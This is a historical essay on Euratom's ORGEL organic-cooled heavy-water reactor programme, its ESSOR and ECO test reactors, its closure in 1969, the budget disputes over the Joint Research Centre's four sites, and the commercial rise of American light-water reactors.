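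The annual budgets were also late. In 1965, 1966 and 1967 the governments were still arguing when the year began, so Euratom started each year on provisional twelfths, monthly instalments that fund an organisation until its budget is agreed.

Prices also rose, and most of ESSOR's supply contracts allowed the suppliers to charge more as a result. The Commission had little power to move money between budget headings. It asked for a revision of the whole programme in 1964 and waited more than a year for a budget increase, which had to last until the end of 1967. ORGEL paid the suppliers with much of the money it had set aside for starting the reactor.

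The builders still kept to their timetable. ORGEL's managers used PERT, an American planning method that maps every task and the tasks it depends on, so planners can see early which delays will hold up the whole job. ESSOR went critical, or first sustained a chain reaction, on 19 March 1967, within 20 days of the date set in 1962. Leny credits PERT with absorbing most of the administrative delays.

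### ECO, a smaller reactor that was also late

Euratom also built a very low-power reactor at Ispra, called ECO, to measure how different arrangements of fuel and heavy water affect the supply of neutrons. *Design criteria, engineering features and experimental program of the ECO reactor* (Bonnaure, Casini and colleagues, 1962) describes the basic method. Physicists fill a tank with standard fuel elements and raise the level of the heavy water until a chain reaction just sustains itself. They then replace the elements in the middle with the type they want to test and measure how much the water level needed to sustain the reaction changes. The difference shows how many more or fewer neutrons the new arrangement leaves to spare.

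France, Canada, Sweden and the United States already had reactors that could make such measurements, and ORGEL had at first paid for tests elsewhere. Leny admits ECO was not essential. He calls it a typical case of ORGEL equipping the laboratory, and says a new reactor needed new features to justify its existence. ECO's maximum power was only one kilowatt, but its fuel elements hung from two crossed sets of 17 rails, and two motors could change the spacing of the whole core continuously between 18 and 30 centimetres. The designers also provided for heating the core to 80 °C, handling used fuel, moving a fuel element in and out during a run, and firing pulses from a particle accelerator.

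The Commission invited bids from three firms that had stayed outside the ESSOR consortia, and gave the contract to the Dutch company Neratoom. The contract took effect on 15 December 1961 and allowed 22.5 months. After 40 months of construction Neratoom had still not finished, and the Commission took over the incomplete reactor in May 1965. It brought the reactor into service on 11 December, four years after the contract began. The work ran late because the civil engineering firm fell behind and Neratoom then ran into unexpected technical difficulties.

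ECO was meant to bring the six countries' heavy-water experiments together in one place, but by the time it was ready, the French had started building a replacement for their own reactor. In 1967 they sold the old reactor to Italy, which set up another centre for the same kind of work in Bologna. ECO produced useful measurements, but Leny concedes that the attempt to concentrate research failed.

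### The American offer

By the end of 1963 the Americans had closed their organic test reactor, and the Canadians were putting more effort into a reactor cooled by boiling water. Critics within the six countries took this as a reason to stop ORGEL.

The United States then changed its mind, and on 24 July 1964 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) launched its own project for an organic-cooled heavy-water reactor, based on favourable studies from its Oak Ridge laboratory. It gave the project 20 million dollars for the first year, when ORGEL was receiving an average of about 13 million a year. It also leased half of WR-1, which gave it the fuel-testing space that ORGEL still lacked.

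On 10 September the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, visited the Euratom Commission in Brussels. Leny writes that Seaborg congratulated the Commission on persevering, acknowledged that ORGEL was ahead and proposed that the two projects work together. Everyone interested in ORGEL saw this as a second chance.

The Commission took five months to send even a provisional reply. On 4 May 1965 it proposed an agreement to the member states, who could not settle its content. The Commission sent another memorandum that November, a draft understanding in March 1966, a table of fields for cooperation in June, and revised versions of the table in December and in February 1967. On 9 March, two weeks after the last revision, the AEC cancelled its project, leaving nothing to discuss.

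Leny doesn't say which governments objected, or to what, so it is hard to judge whether they had good reasons. The delay certainly hurt ORGEL, since a prompt agreement could have given it about two years of shared testing while ESSOR was still under construction. An earlier agreement would probably not have kept the American project going. According to Leny, the AEC stopped for budgetary reasons and because a boom in orders for light-water reactors had left it short of qualified reactor engineers.

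### A competition with one entrant

Member states often complained that the Commission did not tell them enough about its research. In October 1965 the Commission invited industrial firms, electricity producers and research centres from the six countries to Ispra for a detailed account of ORGEL, including the slightly enriched version. By Leny's account the presentation went well, but the West Germans responded that the claims "would be far more credible" with industry behind them.

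Euratom could hardly design a commercial plant by itself, because German industry objected to publicly run reactor development. But a serious design was expensive, and no company would pay for one without a good prospect of building the reactor. Only the Council could offer that prospect, and its support was disappearing. West Germany was increasingly reluctant, Italy had decided to build its own small boiling-water-cooled reactor, Cirene, and Belgium had officially said it had no interest in heavy-water reactors.

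The Commission, which Leny calls irresolute, used money it already had to hold a "prototype competition" instead of asking the Council for a prototype. Firms would design a 250-megawatt ORGEL power station and offer to build it at a stated price, with some guarantees about its fuel and power. Any group of firms whose offer was good enough would receive a premium. The group would keep the premium if nobody built the station, but if it became the industrial architect, Euratom would deduct the premium from its fees. In exchange, the Commission would get wider rights than usual to use the design.

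Officials first discussed the idea on 17 November 1965. The Commission invited offers early in 1967 and work began on 3 July, according to *Fuel Managements for an ORGEL Prototype* (Chambaud, Charrault and colleagues, 1968). Two days earlier, the executives of the three European Communities had merged, so the separate Euratom Commission that had chosen ORGEL no longer existed.

Only one group entered. It consisted of GAAA, Interatom and Montedison (formerly Montecatini), the same companies that had designed ESSOR, with some Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg firms to help estimate the cost of supplies. These companies had nuclear experience, and one of them was German. But their entry was weak evidence that industry believed in ORGEL, because the group already worked for the project, the premium limited its risk, and it subcontracted part of the core design back to ORGEL's own design office.

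Ispra also gave the designers calculations to work from. Chambaud and colleagues, for instance, compared ways of refuelling the plant. One was to push each fuel bundle along its channel in stages while the reactor ran, and another was to move bundles between channels, from the edge of the core towards the centre. Moving them between channels was clearly cheaper if the most heavily used fuel had to come out by a burn-up of about 12,000 MWd/t, but moving them along the channel was better if the fuel could withstand more than about 20,000. The designers therefore had to judge how much burn-up the fuel could withstand without results from ESSOR.

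The group delivered its design on 31 December 1968. Leny considers the construction price fair for a prototype, but the electricity would have cost more than that from a large plant of an established type. Fuel was a particular problem because the carbide and its SAP cladding were expensive to make in small quantities, and would become much cheaper only if a factory could supply several reactors. A customer for the first ORGEL would therefore have had to believe that others would follow.

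ORGEL's managers kept the plant to 250 megawatts because they feared that a larger one would deter a buyer. But the study showed that a plant of 300 to 350 megawatts would have had appreciably lower capital costs.

### ESSOR without its experiments, and the closure

ESSOR had gone critical ten days after the Americans cancelled their project, and it now needed a crew. Contractors had supplied much of the labour during construction, but Euratom's own staff had to operate the reactor, and the Commission had provided almost no posts for them when it decided to build. In 1967 the member states put a ceiling on Euratom's total staff. The Commission gave every vacant post to ESSOR, which stopped recruitment in Ispra's other laboratories and caused resentment there, but the crew still wasn't ready in time.

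The project had little money for temporary staff either, because suppliers' price increases had used it up. Some governments suggested borrowing people from Ispra's general services, but others opposed this. Leny estimates that raising ESSOR to full power took a year longer than it should have.

Since the end of the second programme, Euratom had run on one-year budgets. On 20 December 1968, days before the prototype design arrived, the Council ruled out operating ESSOR's organic circuits in 1969. Nobody had yet proposed to end ORGEL, and Ispra's laboratories were still preparing channels and fuel for those circuits.

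ESSOR reached full power on 19 June 1969. Euratom had built three organic circuits for it, but the only experimental circuit then in the reactor was for Cirene, the Italian design. On 30 June the Council restored the start-up of the organic circuits to the programme for six months. It provided no money for this and asked for the circuits to be used for experiments unrelated to ORGEL. Leny gives the same date for the end of the project.

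The Commission formally made the decision by not proposing a prototype to the member states, but the Council had already left it very little to propose. Without a multi-year programme there was no realistic way to commit a large sum quickly, and electricity companies now preferred light-water reactors, which came with better guarantees. Leny thought that anyone building a prototype in 1969 had to be ready to follow it with a whole series, and confident that the series would produce cheaper electricity than plants already on sale. He admitted that nobody could be certain of that for ORGEL, but objected that the Commission had stopped one heavy-water design without a wider debate about which of the others Europe should keep.

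### What ORGEL cost

The Euratom budget had a separate heading for ORGEL, which received 17.5 million u.a. in the first programme, 64 million in the second and 1.7 million after that, about 83 million in all.

| Item | Million u.a. |
|---|---|
| ESSOR and its laboratories | 45 |
| ECO | 5 |
| Research at Ispra and under contract | 33 |
| Programme money, total | 83 |
| Euratom staff and running costs (estimate) | 60 |
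| Estimated total | 143 |

The programme spent sixty per cent of its money on two test facilities, one not essential and the other never used for an ORGEL experiment.

The estimate for staff is rough because Euratom had no central system for recording the cost of each project. Leny assumed that Euratom employees worked 4,000 man-years on ORGEL. That seems high if staffing peaked at a little over 400, since the project would have needed its peak staff for all ten years, but the figure may include support staff. Leny treats 150 million as the most ORGEL could have cost, which is half of what he reports Britain spent on developing its advanced gas-cooled reactor.

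### How much the delays explain

Leny estimates that resistance to ESSOR delayed it by at least three years: one before the decision to build, one during construction and one between criticality and full power. The first and third are easy to believe, but the second is harder to reconcile with his own report that ESSOR went critical almost exactly on schedule, unless he means that the schedule should have been a year shorter.

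Canada took four years to bring WR-1 into service, from the decision to build it on 3 November 1961 to 2 November 1965. ESSOR took four years and five months from decision to criticality, so Euratom built its test reactor nearly as fast as an experienced national organisation did. Euratom lost most of its time before construction, when it could not decide, and afterwards, when it had no crew.

Leny's main institutional lesson is about Article 7 of the treaty, which required unanimous votes on research programmes. He thinks this rule is poorly suited to a large technical project, where speed matters, and "highly likely to bring such a project to a halt". The end of the second programme supports his view. It had no successor, so ORGEL was left on one-year budgets just when someone had to decide about a prototype.

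Many of the earlier delays had other causes. The Commission hesitated for more than fourteen months over ESSOR, spent eight months on the control-system contracts, failed to plan for an operating crew and kept the Americans waiting for five months. The Council's budget experts imposed the equal yearly slices. Majority voting on research programmes would not have corrected any of this. Some of these problems came from trying to satisfy six countries at once, and others from an inexperienced administration managing its first large construction project.

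The delays reduced ORGEL's chances, but it probably would not have succeeded even with three more years. The American project had one government behind it, plenty of money and no need to share contracts among six countries. By Leny's account it produced excellent technical results, but the AEC still cancelled it after less than three years. If ESSOR had reached full power in 1966 instead of 1969, Euratom would have been looking for ORGEL's first customer just as light-water orders were taking off, so the market would have been much the same.

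Historians who have worked in the archives put more weight on national and commercial interests. Gerlini, citing the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman, treats the argument within France as pivotal because France was ahead of the other members in nuclear energy. Leny presents West Germany as the main opponent and France as a supporter. Both accounts can be true, because France had little to lose by supporting a joint laboratory in Italy that worked on a reactor France was not building itself. According to Gerlini, the French high commissioner for atomic energy, Francis Perrin, broke off talks about giving Euratom the French laboratory at Grenoble, then strongly supported the choice of Ispra.

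*Rethinking Nuclear Integration*, a paper on French and Italian nuclear companies and agencies, dates Euratom's crisis to 1965 and its stagnation to 1967–69. It argues that a common nuclear industry needed several other kinds of integration first, and it objects to the habit of calling Euratom simply a failure. The timing fits ORGEL well, since political support for the project began to fall in 1965. Its technical results were improving that year, so they cannot have been why support fell. Rivalry between reactor designs was already a public issue by then. The documents collected in CVCE's *The causes of the failure* include a speech to the European Parliament on 22 September 1964, twelve days after Seaborg's visit, under the heading of a "war" between reactor systems.

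Leny partly agrees with these historians. He thought the treaty probably contained a better mechanism than Article 7 for a project like ORGEL. He doesn't name it, but the joint undertaking is the obvious candidate. He insisted that any such arrangement must involve industry from the start, including in its finance and organisation, because someone would eventually have to sell the reactors. He also thought that a joint project needs partners who all strongly want the result. By the end of 1965, West Germany doubted that it wanted ORGEL, Italy had its own heavy-water reactor to build, and Belgium didn't want a heavy-water reactor.

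## The Joint Research Centre: four sites without an agreed programme

ORGEL's closure in June 1969 left Euratom with four laboratories and no agreement among its members about what to do with them. The dispute had begun before the closure and lasted until February 1973. It arose partly because Euratom had set out in 1958 to acquire one large laboratory and ended up with several.

### How one laboratory became four

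In April 1958 Guéron, Euratom's research director, told the Commission it could build a centre on an empty site or take over one that a member state already owned. Gerlini reports that Guéron preferred a takeover, which would save several years and make better use of scarce technical staff. The host country would have to promise not to open a new national centre for at least five years without Euratom's approval. The Commission was planning for more than 3,000 people. It wanted the centre to be "populated by happy people, living comfortably", on a site with room to expand, plenty of cooling water and a city nearby.

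Few existing centres were suitable. Saclay, near Paris, was too large for Euratom's budget and too closely tied to the French weapons programme. Guéron saw no technical objection to Grenoble, Karlsruhe or Mol, but that summer the governments offered sites for particular kinds of work. The Dutch offered to host a high-flux reactor and the West Germans a plutonium laboratory. Belgium wanted only a minor centre, because it hoped to host the headquarters of the European Communities. Guéron feared the result would be too diffuse. After the talks about Grenoble broke down, he and Hirsch, Euratom's new president, tried to get the whole of Karlsruhe, but the Germans refused. Guéron accepted Ispra for want of anything better.

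Guzzetti explains the spread of sites mainly by practical needs. Ispra was behind schedule, using existing centres saved time, and the host countries paid a good part of the infrastructure costs. France later blamed the spread on fair return. The offers of 1958 fit the French explanation better, because the governments made them before Ispra was chosen and therefore before its delays. But France had also contributed to the spread by withdrawing Grenoble.

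The table shows what each site did in the 1960s and how much the second programme originally gave it.

| Site | Agreement signed | Main work | Second programme, million u.a. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ispra | July 1959 | General nuclear research, ORGEL, computing | 75 |
| Karlsruhe | 1960 | Plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium | 28 |
| Geel | June 1961 | Precise nuclear measurements | 11 |
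| Petten | July 1961 | Materials tests, research for gas-cooled reactors | 27.5 |

Geel's staff used particle accelerators to measure physical constants that reactor designers everywhere needed. Karlsruhe's staff studied plutonium as a fuel and were the last to start work, in 1965. At Petten, Euratom had intended to build its own high-flux reactor, but in 1960 it decided to save money by using a Dutch one.

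### The handover of Ispra and the search for staff

Ispra was Italy's only large nuclear research centre. Italy had founded it in 1957 around a small American-designed research reactor, and by Gerlini's account the centre took 40 per cent of the country's nuclear budget. Hirsch signed the transfer agreement in Rome on 22 July 1959, a few months after the Italian president had opened the centre. Most Italian newspapers opposed the handover. According to Guzzetti, opponents in parliament accused the government of giving the centre away for nothing. Felice Ippolito, who ran Italy's nuclear research committee, replied that a joint centre would still be partly Italian.

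The transfer took place in stages, so accounts give different dates. Leny dates the handover to 19 July 1960, and the first group of Euratom staff arrived three days later. Gerlini puts the formal transfer on 1 March 1961. In between, Gerhard Ritter, whom Euratom had appointed director, also managed the Italian staff on Italy's behalf. The remaining Italian research groups joined Euratom's organisation only in January 1962.

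When the Centre's new staff arrived, they had no chairs because the departing Italians had taken the furniture. Research did not properly begin until mid-1961. Italy had promised 400 flats by May of that year and 1,500 by December but did not deliver them, so the Centre had to book about 150 hotel rooms.

Euratom began hiring long before it had a site. Drawing on staff recollections collected by Friedrich Geiss, Gerlini writes that it recruited through personal contacts, without advertisements or competitions. The average recruit was 25. New employees got a piece of paper stating their monthly salary, and Euratom could dismiss them at a month's notice or less.

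The figure of about 2,500 staff was a target. Guzzetti reports that the Centre had 1,466 scientific and technical staff in 1961, more than half of them at Ispra, and planned to have 2,530 by the end of 1967. Ispra hired faster than planned in 1961, then fell behind. Euratom paid well, but many scientists preferred national laboratories because they doubted that Euratom had a future. The governments' quarrels therefore made it harder to recruit good people years before the budget cuts.

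### Ispra's ties to Brussels and to ORGEL

*Euratom's Joint Research Centre is working on plans* (Vichney, 1961) describes a visit to Ispra for *Le Monde*. Vichney found that people of five nationalities worked together easily, mostly in French. Their dependence on Brussels irritated them, though Euratom's headquarters thought central control was necessary to share the work fairly among the member states. They also had to invite bids from manufacturers in several countries, which was slow and made it hard to standardise equipment.

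Vichney thought such a mixed group needed one well-defined project to hold it together, and ORGEL was that project. The scientists told him that even if Euratom abandoned the reactor, it would have trained a team that could work on something else. He worried that the best scientists might lose heart if politicians kept disparaging Euratom.

Ispra's lack of a multi-year programme under which it could start new work was a larger problem than the end of ORGEL. Guzzetti writes that most of Ispra's laboratories worked on ORGEL, and the second programme originally gave ORGEL 57 million u.a. and Ispra itself 75 million. By Leny's count, however, ORGEL employed about 35 per cent of Ispra's scientific and technical staff at its peak. Both accounts can be right if many laboratories did some ORGEL work alongside other work. The other 65 per cent of staff already had other work, so the end of ORGEL alone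 should not have left the whole laboratory without a purpose.

### From the quarrel of 1965 to the night of 20 December 1968

The governments' dispute came into the open in May 1965, when the Council discussed the Commission's request for more money. The governments sent their foreign ministers instead of the science ministers who usually attended. According to Guzzetti, France complained that Euratom was wasting money on too many small projects and had used fair return to decide where to put contracts and laboratories. Belgium and West Germany agreed that it was doing too much. The three proposed a shorter list of high-quality projects, including ORGEL, fast reactors and nuclear fusion. West Germany also wanted industry to take the lead. Italy and the Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) wanted Euratom to help them build nuclear power stations quickly, using American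 reactors because these were the cheapest, but France would not accept that.

The ministers granted only a small part of the money, but they moved 34.8 million u.a. from other projects to Ispra, for ORGEL, fast reactors and fusion. Guzzetti describes this as a small success for Italy, which got some of its money back through Ispra. The transfer also tied the laboratory more closely to ORGEL in the year when West Germany and Belgium were losing interest in heavy-water reactors.

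When the second programme expired at the end of 1967, the Council could agree only on an interim budget for 1968. The details of what followed come mostly from *The European nuclear crisis* by the French journalist Gérard (1969), who wanted Euratom to have more power. On 28 November 1968 the French science minister, Robert Galley, proposed limiting Euratom to eight fields, including heavy-water reactors, plutonium, nuclear measurement and fusion. France said it would keep paying for work in these fields, but that the work needed only 35 to 40 per cent of the staff then at Euratom's research centres. Gérard doubted the staffing estimate because the list still included several very large projects.

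The ministers told a committee of senior officials to find a compromise by 20 December. Some governments rejected the committee's proposal, and the ministers went on negotiating into the night. After Jean Rey, the president of the merged Commission, intervened, they agreed on two budgets for 1969:

- a joint programme of 120 million francs, paid for by all six members;
- a supplementary programme of another 120 million francs, paid for by the five members other than France.

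They also gave themselves until 1 July 1969 to agree on a new multi-year programme.

Gérard's francs are French, although he does not say so. He gives the first research programme, worth 215 million u.a., as 1,075 million francs, or five francs per unit. A unit of account equalled a dollar, which at the time bought about 4.94 French francs or 50 Belgian ones. Each of the two programmes was therefore worth about 24 million u.a. CORDIS's *Research and training programme (Euratom) consisting of a joint programme* gives a matching combined total of 48.68 million u.a.

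The 1969 budget was little more than half the second programme's average of about 91 million u.a. a year. France's contribution fell by a larger proportion. If France paid the treaty's 30 per cent of the joint programme and nothing towards the other programme, its payments fell from about 27 million u.a. a year to about 7 million.

Under a supplementary programme each government could choose which work to support. Only the Dutch and West German governments, for example, paid to operate the Petten reactor. This protected individual projects from a French veto over their funding, but it made the Centre's future less secure, because the members now also had to argue about who should pay for the buildings, guards and permanent staff that a laboratory needs whatever experiments it runs.

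### Annual budgets, a strike and the programme of 1973

The deadline of 1 July 1969 passed without a multi-year programme. Geel and Karlsruhe could carry on with routine work and projects the Council had already approved. According to Guzzetti, Ispra and Petten, the two general-purpose laboratories, had no real projects left. In 1970 the Italian federalist Altiero Spinelli became the Commissioner responsible for the Centre. He asked its managers for a reform plan and set up a group of outside experts.

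Late that year Spinelli proposed new employment contracts that would let managers move researchers between jobs, or dismiss them, according to ability instead of rank. Ispra's staff went on strike from 26 November to 7 December. When Spinelli visited a few days later, he told them the Centre had been dying when he took it over, and that he could have left it alone if he had wanted it dead. Senior staff asked him for an agreement with the Italian government to prevent another occupation of the site, because occupying a nuclear establishment was dangerous.

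The outside experts recommended basic research instead of industrial development. In January 1971 the Commission gave the Centre's managers more control over research and money, and dropped the word "nuclear" from the laboratories' official name. It then asked the Council for a three-year programme that would close ORGEL's test reactor ESSOR, restrict supplementary programmes and add 100 staff.

The Council met on 6 December 1971 and argued from ten in the morning until after midnight. Guzzetti quotes Spinelli's account of the meeting, which is partisan but specific. Four delegations supported the plan. Italy fought to keep ESSOR open. France would accept a joint programme that kept Karlsruhe at full strength but reduced Geel to 80 per cent and Ispra to 12, with nothing for Petten. Any government that wanted more could pay for it through supplementary programmes. France also wanted to divide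 the cost of infrastructure, nearly 80 per cent of the Centre's budget, among the programmes. That would have moved much of the bill to West Germany, which refused.

Someone then asked what would happen if the Council approved no programme. Spinelli replied that the Commission would still have to pay salaries and maintenance. The French representative, Jean-Marc Boegner, realised that France would then pay more than under almost any programme the Council might adopt. He argued that the Commission would have to dismiss the staff, but reluctantly conceded that only the Council could decide that. On 20 December the ministers renewed the existing programme for another year and added a few non-nuclear projects.

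In October 1972 the heads of government, meeting in Paris, agreed to extend Community policy to the environment, technology and other new fields. That helped make a settlement possible, and on 5 February 1973 the Council adopted a programme for 1973 to 1976. The Centre gave up industrial reactor development. Its main nuclear subject became fission safety, and it was to provide more services to the Community as a whole, following the example of the measurements bureau at Geel. It could also do non-nuclear research under Article 235 of the Common Market treaty, which let the Council act by unanimous vote where the treaty gave it no specific powers. Italy took responsibility for ESSOR. The Council kept supplementary programmes but cut them sharply.

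By 1974 the Centre had 1,582 scientific and technical staff, about 950 fewer than Euratom had once planned for 1967, even after hiring people from Britain, Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined the Communities. Guzzetti describes the programme as a compromise among governments that wanted to close the Centre, governments that still believed in joint nuclear research, and governments defending a laboratory on their own territory. Spinelli said that he would have accepted closure, but that since the Council could not close the Centre, a flawed reform was better than carrying on as before.

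### What governments kept paying for

The Centre is now the European Commission's science and knowledge service. *60 years of JRC Nuclear Safety and Security*, on the Centre's own website, describes a gradual change from specialised nuclear research to policy advice. Non-nuclear work began in the early 1970s with subjects such as the environment, remote sensing and solar power. The remaining nuclear work includes reactor safety, waste management and checks to prevent the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In 1992 the Karlsruhe laboratory began helping police identify seized nuclear material and determine its age and origin. Construction of a new laboratory there began in 2016. Geel still produces precise nuclear data, and Petten tests materials for present and future reactors.

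The Centre failed as a developer of power reactors, since nobody built a commercial plant to its main design. It has done much better as a scientific service, but its survival does not prove that it was good value. Guzzetti cites a study of its publications from 1974 to 1985, which found that its research was considerable in both volume and influence but cost so much that the Centre's efficiency was in doubt. He adds that nobody has measured the scientific output of the 1960s in the same way.

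Ispra survived partly because it was difficult to close. The treaty had no procedure for abolishing the Centre, Italy wanted to keep the laboratory, and the staff would have cost money even without a programme. These obstacles would have protected the laboratory almost regardless of the quality of its work.

France's position is better evidence that governments valued Karlsruhe and Geel. France was the member keenest to cut the Centre, and it hosted none of the sites, so it had none of its own to protect. Yet its 1968 list of work to support included both plutonium research at Karlsruhe and nuclear measurement at Geel, and in 1971 it was still willing to fund the two sites at or near full strength. The likeliest reason is that this work was useful to every national programme and competed with none of them. French and German reactor designers both needed accurate nuclear data, and Geel supplied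 it without developing a competing reactor.

Petten survived because it had a reactor that particular governments wanted to use and would pay for directly. CORDIS's *JRC supplementary research programme (Euratom)* records a Commission proposal of 1992 for 75 million ECU (the unit that preceded the euro) to run the reactor and prepare experiments. Germany was to pay 42.5 million and the Netherlands 32.5 million. Medicine later became part of the case for the reactor, because reactors of this kind make radioactive substances that hospitals use for diagnosis and treatment. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 27 June 1996 adopting a supplementary research programme* (1996) gives the development of nuclear medicine as a reason for continuing.

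In 2007 the main aim of the supplementary programme was still to run the reactor safely and reliably for more than 250 days a year, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2007)365* (2007). The Netherlands and France funded the programme (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision of 26 November 2007 on a one year extension*, 2007), although in 1971 France had refused to pay anything for Petten.

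## The national programmes and the American light-water reactor

In 1973 the Council took the Joint Research Centre out of industrial reactor development and left that work to national agencies and private firms. They had always had far more money than Euratom, and the national programmes had also won more political support. But most of the reactors that European governments developed for themselves in the 1960s also failed to find buyers, and electricity companies mostly ordered American light-water designs instead.

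### Euratom's budget beside the national ones

The six countries together spent 610 million dollars on nuclear energy in 1962 and 822 million in 1964, according to figures that CVCE (1999) reproduces. Those totals include power stations, which apparently accounted for about 100 million in 1964. New money for Euratom's second programme averaged about 87 million u.a. a year, just over a tenth of the 1964 total.

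The Commission reached much the same proportion in a 1968 White Paper. According to Communauté européenne's summary, *Resolving the Euratom crisis* (1968), the six countries were spending about 800 million dollars a year on civil nuclear research and development, less than 12 per cent of it through Euratom. Euratom's first two programmes had cost 650 million over ten years, roughly what the national programmes spent in 1967 alone.

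Euratom started out about as well funded as the average member's programme, but then fell behind. The six countries' spending rose by a third between 1962 and 1964, while Euratom's five-year budget hardly changed.

France accounted for much of the difference. In 1959 the Commission estimated that France spent as much on nuclear work in one year as Euratom would in five. That would be about 215 million dollars. *Grandes divergencias*, a Spanish-language study of Euratom's members, cites an estimate that France's nuclear budget was at first six times that of the other members. It adds that the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, could spend its money with considerable freedom from the ministries.

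A large part of the French effort was military, however, so the CEA's budget is a poor guide to what France spent on power reactors. According to CVCE's *Differences in nuclear policy* (1997), France wanted the European countries to share the cost of civil research so that it could concentrate on its own nuclear deterrent. West Germany had no weapons programme and no single agency like the CEA. Its government paid research centres and firms such as Siemens for particular projects. The Netherlands spent much less than France, about 25 million dollars in 1964, and Euratom had between three and four times that amount.

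The White Paper also compared the six countries with the United States, and the gap it found is harder to attribute to a shortage of money. The six governments together spent almost as much on civil nuclear research as the American government did, and more in proportion to the size of their economies. In 1968 the six countries had 17 nuclear power stations with a total output of 2,277 megawatts, and the Americans had 15 with 2,299. But the six had only about 20 more under construction or on order, totalling 6,000 megawatts, while the Americans had over a hundred, totalling about 60,000. The new American plants were about twice as large on average.

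The Commission blamed the lack of coordination, which had left Europe with too many overlapping programmes. It had an interest in that conclusion because it was arguing for a stronger Euratom. American manufacturers also had a much larger home market, which no research policy could have given the Europeans. Still, the six countries evidently had enough money between them to develop a competitive reactor.

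### What a single reactor line cost

Comparing individual reactors instead of whole programmes gives a different result. Leny listed ORGEL's costs alongside those of several other projects, including the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), which Britain developed from its first graphite reactors; the steam-generating heavy-water reactor (SGHWR), also British; and Dragon, an international project in Britain that built a high-temperature gas-cooled test reactor.

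| Project | Period | Cost, million u.a. | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORGEL | 1959–69 | 143 | Prototype |
| AGR and its early improvements | Not stated | About 300 | Not stated |
| Advanced AGR versions and SGHWR | To March 1968 | 1,700 | Not stated |
| British fast reactors | To end of 1968 | About 200 | Early exploratory work |
| French fast reactors | To end of 1969 | Nearly 200 | Prototype |
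| West German fast reactors | 1960–67 | About 75 | Demonstration reactor and laboratories for highly radioactive material |
| Dragon | Eleven years to March 1970 | 76 to over 90 | Shared buildings and equipment at the site |

Leny and Orlowski warn that such comparisons are very difficult, because one organisation may count special laboratories or a share of a research centre's equipment while another does not. This matters a great deal for the two British figures, the larger of which is more than five times the smaller, although both concern advanced gas-cooled reactors. Exchange rates add further uncertainty. At the rate that gives 76 million for Dragon, the AGR's £110 million would be about 270 million u.a. instead of 300 million.

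Even so, ORGEL does not appear to have been underfunded. The West German fast-reactor figure excludes laboratories for highly radioactive material, while ORGEL's includes two such laboratories in the ESSOR complex. Without ESSOR's 45 million, ORGEL still cost about 98 million, more than the German project. ORGEL cost about half as much as the AGR, but the AGR became a commercial power station, while ORGEL stopped before the prototype stage, when development becomes most expensive.

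A prototype was not clearly beyond Euratom's means either. Chooz, a light-water station of similar size that France and Belgium built in the same decade, had an estimated cost of 82 million dollars, according to CVCE. Even at twice that cost, an ORGEL prototype would have taken less than two years of Euratom's average research budget. But Euratom could have found that much only by cutting its other programmes, and the members who benefited from them could have vetoed the cuts. The division of Euratom's budget was therefore probably a bigger obstacle to ORGEL than its size.

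### The firms, the utilities and their licences

Each large member state had organisations with their own reactors to defend. In France these were the CEA, which designed reactors and made plutonium for weapons, and Électricité de France (EDF), the nationalised electricity company. They worked together on graphite reactors but wanted different things from them. Plutonium for weapons is best if the fuel is removed early, before unwanted isotopes build up, whereas cheap electricity requires leaving the fuel in as long as possible.

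According to Works in Progress, the operators of EDF1, EDF's first power reactor, held down its output to improve the plutonium, so it generated only about 40 per cent of the electricity it could have, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for reactors in other countries. EDF completed the reactor in 1962 and retired it in 1973. In *Political Designs*, the historian Gabrielle Hecht treats French reactor designs of this period as political choices as much as technical ones. EDF1 supports that reading, since its operators gave up electricity to meet the needs of the weapons programme.

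West German manufacturers entered the business more cheaply by licensing American designs. Siemens licensed the pressurised-water reactor (PWR), a light-water reactor that keeps its water liquid under high pressure, from Westinghouse. AEG licensed the boiling-water reactor (BWR), in which the water turns to steam in the core, from General Electric. In return for fees, such a licence gave a European firm a tested design and the right to manufacture it at home, so the firm could offer customers an established reactor while its own country kept much of the work.

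Siemens used public money to develop heavy-water reactors as well, so it had something to sell whichever type won. ORGEL would have competed with both of its products. German industry told Euratom that public bodies had no right to develop power reactors, but Siemens accepted government contracts for much the same work. The objection was therefore probably as much about who would own the reactor as about who paid for it.

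Italian companies also worked with the Americans. Italy's first three nuclear power stations, each with a different type of reactor, came from British industry, General Electric and Westinghouse. This gave Italian firms experience as suppliers and partners, but no reactor of their own. French industry had a foothold in light water too, because the Schneider group and Westinghouse had set up Framatome in 1958 to build PWRs.

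For part of the decade, people could still believe that European designs would win. Time's *Europe Power Play* describes a European market worth 500 million dollars a year, in which British, German, French and Swedish manufacturers claimed their reactors were cheaper and more efficient than American ones. Western Europe then had 29 nuclear power installations and the United States had 12. In 1965, however, Westinghouse launched an international sales campaign. According to Works in Progress, the campaign heavily emphasised the PWR's lower capital cost, which is the cost of building the station rather than running it.

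### Why light water was hard to beat on price

Natural-uranium reactors are usually expensive to build and cheap to fuel, and light-water reactors are the other way round. Which type produces cheaper electricity therefore depends on interest rates as well as engineering. The owner has to recover the construction cost, with interest, from every kilowatt-hour the station sells:

capital cost per kWh = (construction cost per kW × yearly charge) ÷ hours at full output per year

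Suppose a natural-uranium station costs 50 dollars more per kilowatt to build than its rival, the yearly charge for interest and repayment is 10 per cent, and the station runs for the equivalent of 7,000 hours a year at full output. The difference adds 5 dollars per kilowatt each year, or about 0.7 mills per kilowatt-hour. Euratom's engineers expected electricity from ORGEL to cost between 5 and 6 mills, so the extra construction cost alone could decide a sale. At a yearly charge of 5 per cent, it would add half as much.

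Leny and Orlowski point out that high interest rates in the United States favoured light water. The US Atomic Energy Commission also leased enriched uranium to operators on easier terms than they could get from a bank, so European designs were competing with a reactor whose fuel the American government made cheaper. Resources' *Nuclear Energy in Western Europe*, an American review of developments in 1968, suggests that the United States kept its fuel cheap partly to discourage other countries from building enrichment plants, which can also produce material for weapons.

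Sales then reinforced the light-water reactor's advantage. Utilities wanted guarantees about cost and reliability, which a manufacturer can offer with less risk once it has built several similar plants. Leny called the reactors already on the market "moving targets", because a new design had to beat the price light-water reactors would have reached by the time it was ready.

### What became of the national heavy-water reactors

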